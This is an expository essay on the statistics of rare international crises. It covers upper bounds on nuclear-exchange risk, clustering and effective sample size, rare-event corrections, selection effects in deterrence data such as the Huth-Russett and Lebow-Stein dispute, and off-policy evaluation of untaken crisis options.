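No crisis between two nuclear-armed states has led to a nuclear exchange, so the observed rate is zero. Suppose there have been twenty such crises, independent of one another and each with the same risk p of an exchange. The chance that all twenty pass without an exchange is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139. At 95 percent confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a risk per crisis as high as about 14 percent or as low as one in a million.

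Surgeons face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend using 3/n as the upper limit on the probability of such an event, where n is the number of cases observed without it and is above 30. By that rule, it would take 300 crises without an exchange to bring the limit down to 1 percent.

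Twenty is a realistic number of crises. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, analyzed 52 nuclear crisis dyads from 1946 to 2001. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, point out that these are 26 pairs of states, each entered twice, once from each side, and that the pairs come from only 20 crises. At that rate, 300 crises would take more than eight centuries. An analyst who mistakenly counted dyads or pairs instead of crises would get a limit of 5.6 percent from 52 or 11 percent from 26, though the history is the same.

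Adding more kinds of disaster raises the limit. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* applies a common correction to this problem, dividing the 5 percent error allowance among the outcomes that have not happened. With three such outcomes, for example a warning shot, a battlefield strike and an attack on a city, the limit on each becomes about 18.5 percent.

Long stretches without large conventional wars are also weak evidence that the risk of war has fallen. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates a world in which that risk never changes and compares it with the "long peace" from 1940 to 2003, when five or fewer large wars began. Most of the simulated histories contain a period at least as long and as peaceful. How large a war will become is hard to forecast, even once it has started. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), a model of how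 fighting intensifies forecasts a very wide range of possible sizes for civil wars already under way.

The 14 percent figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and a government that planned for that much risk in every crisis might make poor decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should be candid rather than conservative, and should combine the data with what they already believe, which statisticians call a prior. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. With no events in twenty cases, two common choices, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, give average risks of 4.5 percent and 2.4 percent.

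But with so little data, an informative prior largely determines the answer. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1 percent and another at 10 percent, and each is as confident as if the estimate came from a hundred earlier crises. After twenty crises without an exchange, the first should lower the estimate to 0.8 percent and the second to 8.3 percent, so they still disagree by a factor of ten.

### Repeated rivals and extra rows

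These calculations treat each crisis as independent, but four of Kroenig's twenty crises were between India and Pakistan, and most of the others involved the Soviet Union. Two crises between the same rivals share geography, old grievances and sometimes leaders, so the second adds less information than a crisis between two other states would. The International Crisis Behavior Project counts 39 protracted conflicts in its data.

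Effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of independent, equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the data at hand. If n crises come in clusters of m, and the outcomes of any two crises in a cluster have correlation ρ, then for estimating an average it equals

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

All 512 crises count in full when ρ is 0, and each cluster counts as a single case when ρ is 1. With clusters of five and a ρ of 0.3, the 512 crises provide as much information as 512 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 233, independent crises. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because there are too few wars to estimate ρ precisely. If ρ were 0.1, the result would be about 366.

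If each group of rivals uses only one of the two actions, a test with 233 effective cases could reliably distinguish a 5 percent risk only from a risk of about 16 percent or higher, up from 12 percent before the correction. This threshold rises less when the same rivals have tried both actions, because whatever they have in common affects both sides of the comparison. The same correction would roughly reduce the twenty nuclear crises to nine effective cases and raise the upper limit on the risk of an exchange from 14 to 28 percent.

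Researchers often enlarge their samples by splitting crises into smaller units, such as pairs of states, months or events. A year-long crisis makes twelve monthly rows but has only one beginning and one end. ICBe has 18,783 events in 471 crises, or about forty per crisis. If the question is whether a crisis ended in war, every row from the same crisis has the same answer, so ρ is 1 and the formula gives 471. The extra rows help with other questions, such as what usually follows an ultimatum, though moves within a crisis still depend on one another.

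Splitting a crisis into pairs of states causes a subtler problem, because pairs that share a member aren't independent either. Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021) note in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* that treating such pairs as independent would mean that Germany's war with Poland in 1939 had nothing to do with its war with Britain. They reanalyzed the articles published in *International Organization* from January 2014 to January 2020 that had suitable data on pairs of states. The published standard errors for the main variables were on average about half what they should have been. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an analyst who reports half the correct standard error is in effect claiming four times as much data as there is.

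However, 67 percent of the statistically significant findings stayed significant after the correction. This counts in favor of the field, although the correction only covers pairs that share a country. An alliance between two states can also influence a rival alliance between two others, and in that case the true uncertainty is even larger.

The loss can be much greater in data on disputes. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) reanalyzes 39,988 yearly observations of 1,178 pairs among 146 states between 1885 and 1991. Accounting for shared countries and repeated observations, rather than ignoring both, made some standard errors about ten times as large. For those estimates, the roughly 40,000 observations held about as much information as 400 independent ones. The estimated effect of international organizations on disputes was no longer statistically significant.

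A clustering mistake helped support a policy conclusion in Kroenig's study, which found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal tended to win crises. Higgins and colleagues discovered that the variable used to group related rows had 17 groups instead of 26. Fixing it raised the standard error by about 43 percent and the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if arsenals made no difference) from 0.003 to 0.04. A better adjustment for the small number of groups raised the p-value to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

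They then left out one crisis at a time. With the better adjustment, the result was significant only when they dropped the Angolan war. They found stronger support for a different factor, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but advised against drawing firm conclusions from such a small dataset. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), different studies find that nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on crisis outcomes, depending on which cases they include and how they code and model them.

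### What rare-event corrections can repair

King and Zeng (2001) showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. In a dataset with thousands of peaceful cases and five wars, the peaceful cases show clearly how high a risk factor can go without war, but the wars show much less clearly how low it can be when war occurs. The lowest value among the five wars is probably above the lowest value at which war is possible, so the model draws the line between peace and war too high.

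Their correction has two steps. The first removes the bias in the model's coefficients. In the simplest case, where all crises have the same risk π, the estimated log-odds of war (the logarithm of the odds) are off by about

(π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π))

With 512 crises and a risk of 1 percent, this is −0.10, so the estimated odds of war are about 9 percent too low.

The second step allows for uncertainty in the coefficients. Suppose a model estimates a 5 percent chance of war in a crisis, with a standard error of 1 in the log-odds. The probability is 1.9 percent one standard error down and 12.5 percent one standard error up, so averaging over the uncertainty gives more than 5 percent. King and Zeng's formula adds 0.45 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 1², or 0.021, raising the estimate to 7.1 percent. In their simulations with 500 cases, of which 2.8 percent were events, the largest gap between corrected and ordinary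 probabilities averaged about 3 percentage points. The average was still 1.8 points with 20,000 cases, of which 0.15 percent were events.

King and Zeng also questioned how researchers collect data, which their *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (2001) treats as the more important problem. One of their datasets has a row for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of its 303,814 rows record a war, and most pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, were never likely to fight. Because the wars carry most of the information, a researcher can keep all of them, add a random sample of peaceful cases two to five times as large, and use the resources saved to collect better variables. The sample will contain too many wars, but the researcher can correct for this with one adjustment to the model's odds of war. If half the sample is at war, for example,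 dividing those odds by about 290 matches them to the true share.

Crisis researchers could use this approach to find out what governments knew when they made their choices. Doing so for five hundred crises would be a huge task, but it might be feasible for 26 wars and a hundred randomly chosen peaceful crises.

None of this adds wars to the data. With five wars in 512 crises, the 95 percent interval for the odds of war runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 times the estimate, so a 9 percent correction makes little difference. The method also assumes that cases are independent, and it can't recover cases missing from the list.

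It also needs at least one event. King and Zeng avoided simulating very rare events in small samples because some of those samples would have had no events, which is the situation with nuclear exchanges. A related method by Firth does give an estimate for zero events in twenty cases, and it is the same 2.4 percent as before because the method uses the Jeffreys prior.

### Learning more from the same cases

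The count of 512 situations assumes that each one provides no information about the others. A logistic regression without interactions needs less data because it assumes that each feature changes the log-odds of war by the same amount whatever the other features are, which leaves ten numbers to estimate instead of 512. But a model with that assumption cannot answer the main question in the dispute between the deterrence and spiral models, which is whether firmness restrains an expansionist adversary and provokes a frightened one.

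A modeler who takes that dispute seriously can use theory to choose one interaction, between firmness and the adversary's aims, and leave out the hundreds of others. That interaction is still hard to measure, because detecting a five-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many crises as detecting a single five-point effect, or roughly 3,400 in all.

Theory can also help researchers choose a few good variables. Chen and colleagues expect leaders' domestic incentives to predict escalation better than the balance of power does, because a leader who faces severe punishment for conceding may press on even when escalation is likely to turn out badly. They also cite Blair and Sambanis (2020), who found that theory made forecasts more accurate, although more than half of the cases their model flagged as high-risk did not lead to war.

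Another option is partial pooling, which borrows strength across related groups of cases. Suppose 5 percent of all crises end in war, but one pair of rivals has had one war in five crises. Taking those rivals alone gives a 20 percent risk, which relies heavily on one event, while ignoring their history gives 5 percent. A common form of partial pooling estimates the risk as

(wars + k × overall rate) / (crises + k), where k = (1 − ρ)/ρ

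The correlation ρ is the same one that reduces the effective sample size. When ρ is 0.3, crises between the same rivals are much alike, so their own history gets a lot of weight and the estimate is 15 percent. When ρ is 0.05, other rivals' crises get more weight and the estimate is 8 percent. Rivals with five crises and no war would get an estimate of 1.6 percent at the higher correlation or 4 percent at the lower one, instead of zero. These estimates are more sensible than the raw rates, but they depend on ρ, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen wars.

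Pooling is most attractive for nuclear crises, because the record contains many conventional wars but no nuclear exchange. It works only if similar causes drive both kinds of conflict. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* argues that even nuclear crises differ from one another in how they work, which would make it risky to pool the twenty nuclear crises together, let alone with the other five hundred crises.

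## Accounting for crises that never happened

All of these calculations take the list of crises as given. But a confrontation gets onto the list only if some government chose to start it, and governments tend to avoid challenging rivals they expect to fight back. When a promise to defend an ally deters a challenge entirely, there is no threat or mobilization for a coder to record. Crisis data therefore contain the failures of general deterrence, which operates before a crisis, but almost none of its successes.

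The missing confrontations probably differ from the recorded ones, because the resolve that leads a government to start a crisis also makes it more likely to fight once the crisis is under way. This difference causes a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the process that puts cases into the data also affects their outcomes. As a result, a policy that prevents wars can appear to cause them.

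### A commitment that halves the number of wars

Suppose 100 governments are each considering whether to challenge a small state that a great power protects. Eighty of them have low resolve, and once in a crisis they go to war 10 percent of the time. The other 20 have high resolve and go to war 60 percent of the time. If the great power's commitment looks weak, all 100 start a crisis. If it looks strong, only 10 of the low-resolve governments and 15 of the high-resolve ones do.

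| | Weak commitment | Strong commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Crises started by low-resolve challengers | 80 | 10 |
| Crises started by high-resolve challengers | 20 | 15 |
| Recorded crises | 100 | 25 |
| Wars | 8 + 12 = 20 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Wars per recorded crisis | 20% | 40% |
| Wars per potential challenger | 20% | 10% |

The strong commitment prevents ten wars by deterring 75 challengers, but none of them leaves a record. A model trained on the recorded crises would therefore learn that the commitment doubles the risk of war, from 20 to 40 percent, and it might advise against it. The risk per crisis rises because high-resolve challengers start 60 percent of the crises instead of 20 percent, not because any government becomes more likely to fight. An analyst who could measure resolve would compare challengers with the same resolve and find no difference in risk, but governments in a crisis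 tend to hide their resolve. A longer record would only make the model's estimate of 40 percent more precise.

The same distortion can hide a real benefit that a commitment has once a crisis begins. Suppose a strong commitment also makes every challenger a fifth less likely to fight, cutting the two chances of war to 8 and 48 percent. The 25 crises then produce 8 wars, a rate of 32 percent, which still looks worse than 20 percent. The commitment would have to halve both chances for the recorded rates to match.

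### Fifty-eight cases or ten

In the late 1980s, two pairs of political scientists disagreed about how often a threat made during a crisis prevents an attack. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, defended a list of 58 crises between 1885 and 1983. In each, a challenger threatened another state (the protégé), and a third state (the defender) responded with a threat on the protégé's behalf. They counted 34 successes, or 59 percent. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, disputed most of the list. According to Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, they examined 67 cases from its two versions and accepted only 10, of which at most two were successes.

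Both sides used nearly the same definition. A threat succeeds if the challenger considers an attack but gives it up because the defender has persuaded it that the consequences would be unacceptable. The two sides disagreed about what evidence a coder needs to code a case as a success.

Huth and Russett identified cases by behavior. They included a case if leaders on the challenger's side were at least considering force, if this left visible traces such as official statements or troop movements, and if the defender then responded in kind. They counted the defender's threat as a failure if the challenger attacked and the fighting killed more than about 200 people, or if the challenger won major concessions by threatening force. By these rules, Israel's threat against Syria in 1970 succeeded, because Syria's intervention in Jordan stayed below the death threshold. Lebow and Stein classified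 the same episode as compellence, because Syria had already attacked and the threat was meant to make it stop.

The critics' best argument is that an attack that never came is evidence that a deterrent threat worked only if someone had intended to attack. Armies move for many reasons, so Lebow and Stein wanted documents and other evidence, read in context, to show that both sides were serious. They concluded that Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and that Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff. If they are right, counting these cases as successes credits the defender with stopping an attack that was never going to happen. They applied this standard so strictly that only one robust success remained, an American threat that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett replied that this case didn't belong on their list, because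 the United States had threatened to cut off aid, not to use force.

Huth and Russett defended their rules by arguing that a coder who already knows whether a challenger attacked needs written criteria, independent of that outcome, for judging how serious the challenger was, and that their critics had none. For many cases, the documents needed to make that judgment don't exist. Huth and Russett also objected to requiring that a defender demonstrate its resolve before a case counts as deterrence. Resolve may help make a threat work, so a researcher who includes only cases with resolute defenders can't test whether it matters. And challengers who are probing but haven't decided to attack are just the kind a threat ought to stop, so excluding them removes deterrence successes from the data.

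This last argument seems right if the question is when threats work, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaints about particular cases. Huth and Russett were also not wholly consistent, because they defended including bluffs in principle but had dropped some cases from their first list after finding that the supposed attacker never intended to attack. Some disagreements arose because the two sides used different sources. For the Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946, Huth and Russett used British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements, while Lebow and Stein cited historians who saw only diplomatic pressure.

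Huth and Russett took their list as evidence that leaders weigh costs and respond to credible threats. Lebow and Stein thought that leaders with a strong motive to challenge become prone to biases and ignore warnings, which would explain why threats almost never worked in their version of the list. A model trained on Huth and Russett's list would recommend threats freely, while one trained on Lebow and Stein's version would almost never recommend them.

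### Why the most believable threats fail

Fearon thinks neither side noticed what the disagreement was about. Classical deterrence theory holds that a threat is more likely to work when it is more credible, meaning that the target more strongly expects the defender to carry it out. The theory covers only the decision to attack and omits the earlier decision to start a crisis, which changes who is left to be deterred.

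His argument depends on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down. A challenger who expects the defender to resist will start a crisis only if it is ready to fight, because otherwise it would probably have to back down and suffer that damage. The defender knows this, so it has little reason to bluff, and its counterthreat is believable. But the challenger allowed for that counterthreat before starting the crisis, so it doesn't change the challenger's decision. When challengers expect no resistance, however, opportunists start crises in the hope of easy gains. Defenders are then tempted to bluff, and their doubtful counterthreats often work because the challengers never wanted a fight.

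Credible threats therefore fail more often across cases, even though more credibility would help in any single case. Lebow and Stein kept only the crises in which both sides were serious, which are the ones where a threat was least likely to work. Their low success rate is what one should expect if leaders behave rationally, but they took it as evidence that leaders do not. Neither the 59 percent nor the 20 percent success rate measures how well threats prevent war, because each describes only the challengers included under a particular selection rule.

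Of the signals sent during the July 1914 crisis, the one that German leaders believed least came closest to changing their minds. Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to fight, so Serbia's mobilization was entirely believable and had no effect. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought a war with Russia about as likely as one confined to Serbia. When Russia began to mobilize, the German leaders soon believed it would fight, and they pressed on. They thought British intervention the least likely and still doubted it on August 4, the day Britain declared war. Yet after a British warning reached Berlin on the night of July 29, Bethmann twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint.

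Fearon contrasts this with a dispute of 1903, when Germany used warships to make Venezuela pay its debts. German diplomats had sounded out Washington and expected no resistance. The United States then massed its fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, though historians still doubt that Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. Fearon calls the evidence from 1914 supportive but not decisive, partly because it rests on a guess about what an earlier British warning would have done.

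A second gap in the classical theory is that it treats a challenger as choosing between attack and no attack, while most challengers would rather get what they want as a concession. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France helped dissuade Hitler from invading Czechoslovakia and gave him the Sudetenland. Whether deterrence succeeded depends on whether one compares that outcome with an invasion or with a smaller concession, and the theory doesn't specify which. A model trained on a success-or-failure column therefore depends on the comparison a coder chose in each of the 58 cases.

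### What the 58 cases show when reread

The selection argument's predictions differ from the classical ones, and Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, tested them on Huth and Russett's data. He distinguished what a challenger could know before it made its threat from what it learned afterward. An alliance is visible beforehand, so it should discourage challenges and, for that reason, be associated with deterrence failure in the crises that still occur. A defender's conduct during the crisis gives the challenger new information and should be associated with deterrence success.

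To check this, he first tested which visible ties predicted that the defender would fight when its threat failed. He then tested whether the same ties predicted that the threat would work. If his argument is right, ties that predict the defender will fight should also predict that its threat will fail.

| Tie between defender and protégé | Correlation with the defender fighting (24 failed threats) | Correlation with the threat succeeding (58 cases) |
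|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Shared border or short sea crossing | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Arms supplied to the protégé | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Three of the four signs reverse. The exception is trade, which predicts that the defender will fight but not that its threat will fail. Fearon suggests that, if this result isn't an accident, challengers may have overlooked trade ties. The arms result is also odd, because defenders were less likely to fight for the states they armed most heavily. Defenders may have supplied weapons as an easier substitute for a promise they didn't mean to keep.

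The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears. With 58 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and none in the right-hand column does. The alliance effect becomes statistically significant in a model with nine variables, but the data for that model include only 24 failures. The model's estimate implies that an alliance multiplies the odds of failure by more than 1,400, which is implausibly large and typical of a model with too many variables for its data.

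Fearon's other results come from simpler counts. When a minor power challenged a major one, the major power's threat worked in 18 of 20 cases. In the remaining crises, the defender's threat worked in 16 of 38, or 42 percent. (The article prints 34 instead of 38.) Fearon's explanation is that weak states challenge strong ones only over matters the strong state may not care about, as when Guatemala threatened Belize or Libya threatened Chad, so a firm response surprises them. The classical explanation is that weaker states back down before stronger ones, but a minor power already knows it is weaker when it makes the challenge.

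Here selection makes threats look more effective than they are. A great power that attributed the 90 percent to its strength might expect the same result from any small adversary. One of the two failures was the American attempt to deter North Vietnam in 1964–65, one of the few cases in which the challenger seems to have expected armed resistance from the start.

The record on nuclear weapons shows the same pattern. After 1945, threats by nuclear-armed defenders worked in 12 of 15 cases, and threats by other defenders worked in 2 of 9. But Fearon finds at most two cases in which fear of a nuclear attack could have persuaded the challenger to back off. He attributes the difference to what was at stake, since only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with its protégé, compared with five of the nine others.

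Threats failed more often between states that had faced each other in a crisis before (22 of 40 crises) than between states that had not (2 of 18). (The article gives 18 of 40, which is the number of successes.) Huth had concluded that a defender's past conduct mattered, because its threats failed more often after it had bullied the same challenger or given in to it. Fearon showed that this comparison mixed the effect of having had a past crisis with the effect of how the defender behaved in it. Among rivals with a past crisis, differences in failure rates as large as those between bullying, yielding and standing firm would appear by chance about one time in three. A model could learn from the original analysis that backing down ruins a reputation, which the cases can't establish.

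### War in the error term

Selection continues after a crisis begins. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that bargaining removes from the record the relationships a forecaster looks for. A statistical model's error term covers whatever its variables leave unexplained. As in the bargaining theory behind Chen and colleagues' comparison with the stock market, the two sides build whatever both can see into the terms of a settlement. They go to war because of what they can't see, and an outside researcher usually can't see it either. Gartzke concluded that scholars will often do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

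In a simple bargaining model, a challenger has a 30 percent chance of winning a disputed territory by force. War would cost it between nothing and 20 percent of the territory's value, with every amount in between equally likely, and only the challenger knows the figure. War would cost the defender 10 percent. The defender makes one offer, and the challenger accepts it or fights. The defender does best by offering 25 percent of the territory. Challengers with costs below 5 percent will refuse that offer, so the chance of war is 25 percent.

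Now suppose the challenger has a 70 percent chance of winning. The best offer rises to 65 percent, and again a quarter of challengers refuse. In general, if p is the challenger's chance of winning, C its highest possible cost and d the defender's cost, then (as long as d is below C and the offer isn't negative)

best offer = p − (C − d)/2

chance of war = (C − d)/2C

The balance of forces, p, no longer appears in the second line. A model trained on thousands of such crises could predict almost perfectly how much land each side would get, but the balance of forces would not help it predict war.

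But the other two quantities still affect the chance of war. If the defender's cost rises from 10 to 15 percent, it makes a more generous offer and the chance of war falls to 12.5 percent, even though both sides can observe that cost. Gartzke's argument therefore counts most heavily against measures of power. It counts less against factors that change the cost of war or the two sides' uncertainty about each other, though good measures of uncertainty are rare.

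### Modeling the choices on both sides

One remedy is to build the adversary's reasoning into the statistics. Signorino and Tarar, in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, did this with the same 58 crises. Their model has two decisions. The attacker chooses whether to attack, and if it does, the defender chooses whether to fight or yield. Each side has private reasons that neither its opponent nor the researcher can see, so the model gives probabilities:

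p_d = Φ( [U_d(war) − U_d(yield)] / √2 )

p_a = Φ( [p_d U_a(war) + (1 − p_d) U_a(yield) − U_a(peace)] / √(p_d² + (1 − p_d)² + 1) )

Here p_d is the chance that the defender fights and p_a the chance that the attacker attacks. Each U is the value one side places on an outcome, so U_a(yield) is what the attacker gains if the defender yields. The cumulative normal function Φ turns a difference in value into a probability. The second equation includes p_d because the attacker forecasts the defender's response before moving, so anything that makes the defender readier to fight also affects the attacker's choice.

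This structure lets a single factor raise the risk of war in one situation and lower it in another. In one of their scenarios, the defender and protégé have half the attacker's forces. The defender would yield, the attacker knows it, and the chance of war is 2 percent. When they have three-quarters of the attacker's forces, the defender will fight but the attacker isn't deterred, and the chance of war is 96 percent. When they have a quarter more forces than the attacker, the chance falls to 24 percent. Trade and arms transfers also rise across the scenarios. Someone relying on a logistic regression without interactions would conclude that a weak ally should either always be armed or never be.

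Signorino and Tarar report that their model correctly predicts the outcome in 93 percent of the crises. But it has 21 coefficients, with fewer than three crises for each, and nearly all of that success is on the cases used to fit it. When they removed two Soviet confrontations with Japan on the Manchurian border, the model still correctly predicted a Soviet retreat in 1937, when Japan matched the Soviet forces at the front, and war in 1938, when Japan sent half as many. They also removed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and used the model to predict what the United States would have done without nuclear weapons. It gave a probability close to 1 that the United States would have surrendered Berlin. This confidence about an event that never took place is drawn from 57 other crises, and it reflects how tightly the model fits those crises more than it reflects evidence about Berlin.

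The bigger limitation is that the model takes the crisis as given and leaves out the challenger's decision to threaten. It therefore accounts for strategic behavior within a crisis but not for crises that never began. One result suggests that the selection effect remains. Attackers appear to value war more when the defender and protégé are allies, and Signorino and Tarar suspect this is because only determined states challenge a defender's ally at all. Modeling the whole sequence would require distinguishing more outcomes, and they judged that they had too little data for that.

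### Adding the near crises

The other remedy is to find some of the missing cases. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, collected 86 near crises from 1918 to 2015. In these confrontations, leaders perceived a threat and limited time but no higher chance of fighting, and none grew into a full crisis. Examples include the 1995 fishing dispute between Canada and Spain and the 2001 collision of an American and a Chinese aircraft near Hainan. Pairs of researchers searched news archives month by month, then the team checked the candidates against scholarly sources. About half the candidates were rejected at the first stage, and only about a quarter of those that reached the second went straight into the data.

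Iakhnis and James compared the near crises with 470 crises, and separately estimated which crises became full-scale wars.

| Feature | Near crises | Crises | Effect on the chance that a crisis becomes a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in the Middle East | 17% | 15% | Rises from 3.9% to 8.1% |
| Between neighboring states | 38% | 68% | No clear effect |
| Triggered by violence | 22% | 47% | Rises by 5.5 points |
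| Part of a protracted conflict | 34% | 58% | Rises by 23 points if the conflict includes a long war |
| Only one or two states involved | 64% | 20% | 2.6% with one or two states, 17.5% with more than six |

Including near crises changes the interpretation of two features. A model trained only on crises would mark the Middle East as dangerous, but the region's share of crises is no higher than its share of near crises. Whatever makes the region dangerous seems to operate after a crisis has begun. The same model would treat shared borders as irrelevant, although they clearly distinguish crises from near crises. The article reports the opposite relationship, and calls it surprising, because its table swaps the percentages for neighboring and distant states. The underlying counts, 321 of 470 crises between neighbors, agree with earlier research.

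Some of the other contrasts are less informative. Few near crises started with violence, but that is expected because a near crisis by definition lacks a perceived rise in the chance of fighting. At the next stage, some of the fighting that a violent trigger predicts has already begun, as in Korea in 1950.

The combined data also can't give the chance that a near crisis will become a crisis. The 86 near crises include only those that didn't escalate, and Iakhnis and James had not yet coded the early stages of the 470 that did. Dividing 470 by the combined total would imply that 85 percent of confrontations escalate into crises. Iakhnis and James see the small number of near crises as a sign that their definition picks out events that could easily have gone either way. A more likely reason is that mild confrontations get little press coverage, a problem they acknowledge, especially for Africa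 and the early decades.

Even a complete list of near crises would recover only some of the missing cases. In the example of the 100 challengers, a strong commitment kept 75 out. Some of the 75 might have made a demand and dropped it, which would leave a near crisis to find, but those that never made a demand would leave nothing to find. The rate of war under the strong commitment would fall to the 20 percent seen under the weak one only if at least 25 of the 75 turned up as near crises.

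In *Understanding Near Crises and Escalation in World Politics*, Lobell, James and colleagues (2025) use the near-crisis data and case studies to examine why some near crises become full crises. For example, North Korea's missile movements in 2009 became a crisis, but Iran's ballistic missile test in 2015 did not. They conclude that preventive action during a near crisis is far more valuable than action in a full crisis. That may well be right, but governments may find prevention easiest in the disputes that were least likely to grow, so the selection problem in the crisis data could also affect the near-crisis data.

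### The order of moves in 475 crises

If the outcomes of crises mislead, the moves inside them might be more informative. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) analyzed the sequence of actions in 475 crises, combining ICBe's human-coded events with a second set generated by a language model. They treated a government as either in crisis or stable, and examined how each kind of action changed the chance that a crisis would continue.

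This makes the old argument between the deterrence and spiral models testable with data. Everybody agrees that a mobilization or a blockade is a sign of crisis. According to the spiral model, such actions also prolong the crisis, so the actions that best indicate danger also create it. Deterrence theory implies that some of them end the crisis by persuading the other side to back down. Douglass and colleagues estimated whether the time remaining in a crisis was longer or shorter after each action, and found support for neither model in its classic form.

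The length of a crisis is a questionable measure of escalation. A crisis can end quickly because one state is conquered and surrenders, or last for months because the parties are negotiating patiently. If leaders mobilize mostly in crises that would have lasted anyway, mobilizing will also seem to prolong them. All 475 confrontations had already become crises, so the result can't show whether firmness prevents crises from starting.

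Douglass and colleagues argue that the theories average over conditions that matter. They cite the series of crises before the First World War as an example of how the same move can calm one crisis and inflame another. A model that gave mobilization a single score would have been wrong about either those earlier crises or July 1914.

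## Judging options that leaders did not take

Each crisis in the data shows the result of one course of action. Kennedy ordered a blockade in 1962, so no record can contain the result of the air strike that Taylor wanted. Any estimate of that result is a counterfactual, a claim about how events would have gone had leaders acted differently. A learned policy relies on counterfactuals whenever it recommends something leaders did not do, and it would be of little use if it only ever recommended what they did.

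Estimating the missing outcome from similar crises depends on overlap, meaning that leaders in similar situations took each of the actions being compared. Even a large dataset can lack overlap.

### Four strikes in forty crises

Take 40 similar crises in which leaders struck 4 times and held back 36 times, and a proposed policy that would strike half the time. Estimating how a new policy would have done, from data that old decisions produced, goes by the name of off-policy evaluation. The simplest method gives each past crisis a weight:

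w = (chance that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (chance that past leaders took it)

Past leaders struck in 10 percent of crises, and the new policy would strike in 50 percent, so each strike gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each crisis without a strike gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If war followed 1 of the 4 strikes and 2 of the 36 crises without a strike, the estimated rate of war under the new policy is (5 × 1 + 0.56 × 2)/40, or about 15 percent.

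That estimate leans heavily on four crises. If the one strike that led to war had ended peacefully, the estimate would be 3 percent, and if a second strike had led to war, it would be 28 percent. The effective sample size shows how much information the uneven weights have cost:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 40² / (4 × 5² + 36 × 0.56²) ≈ 1,600 / 111 ≈ 14

The loss is much smaller for a policy that stays close to what leaders already did.

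| How often the new policy strikes | Weight of a past strike | Weight of a past decision to hold back | Effective cases out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.89 | 36 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.56 | 14 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Most crises also involve more than one decision. If each of the 40 crises required five such choices in a row, the five weights would multiply. Each choice leaves about 36 percent of the information, so five leave 0.36⁵, or 0.6 percent, about a quarter of one case. The formula gives at least 1 for any actual set of weights, so a result close to 1 means that a single crisis is determining the answer. So much information is lost because half of all crises under the new policy would include three or more strikes, while fewer than one in a hundred did under the old leaders. An analyst would need about 2,400 crises to get back to 14 effective cases.

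If leaders never struck, the weight for a strike has zero in its denominator and the method fails. Without further assumptions, the chance of war after a strike could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose leaders held back in all 40 crises and war followed in two of them. The policy of striking half the time would then lead to war in between 2.5 and 52.5 percent of crises, and more data on holding back would hardly narrow that range.

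An average can also conceal a lack of overlap. If all four strikes came in the ten crises against adversaries without nuclear weapons, and none in the thirty against nuclear-armed adversaries, an analyst who ignored this would still compute 14 effective cases. Yet a government facing a nuclear-armed adversary could learn nothing about strikes from them. The 10 percent in the denominator is also an estimate of how likely leaders were to strike, and it has to account for everything that influenced both their choice and the outcome. If leaders struck when secret intelligence made war look likely anyway, the weights will not correct for the influence of that intelligence.

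### When the answer comes from the model

Analysts often handle missing cases by fitting a model of outcomes and using it to predict what would have followed from the action nobody took. A model will produce a number for any input, however strange. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, give the example of a linear model in which one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income, which implies that fifty more years would add $50,000.

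The usual measures of uncertainty do little to show when a result depends on the choice of model, because they are calculated as if the model's form were correct. King and Zeng fit a straight line and a curve to the same simulated data and got nearly identical results within the range of the data. Outside that range, the predictions soon diverged, often so far that neither model's confidence interval contained the other's prediction. Their companion paper, *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proves that the further a question lies from the data, the more the answer can depend on the choice of model.

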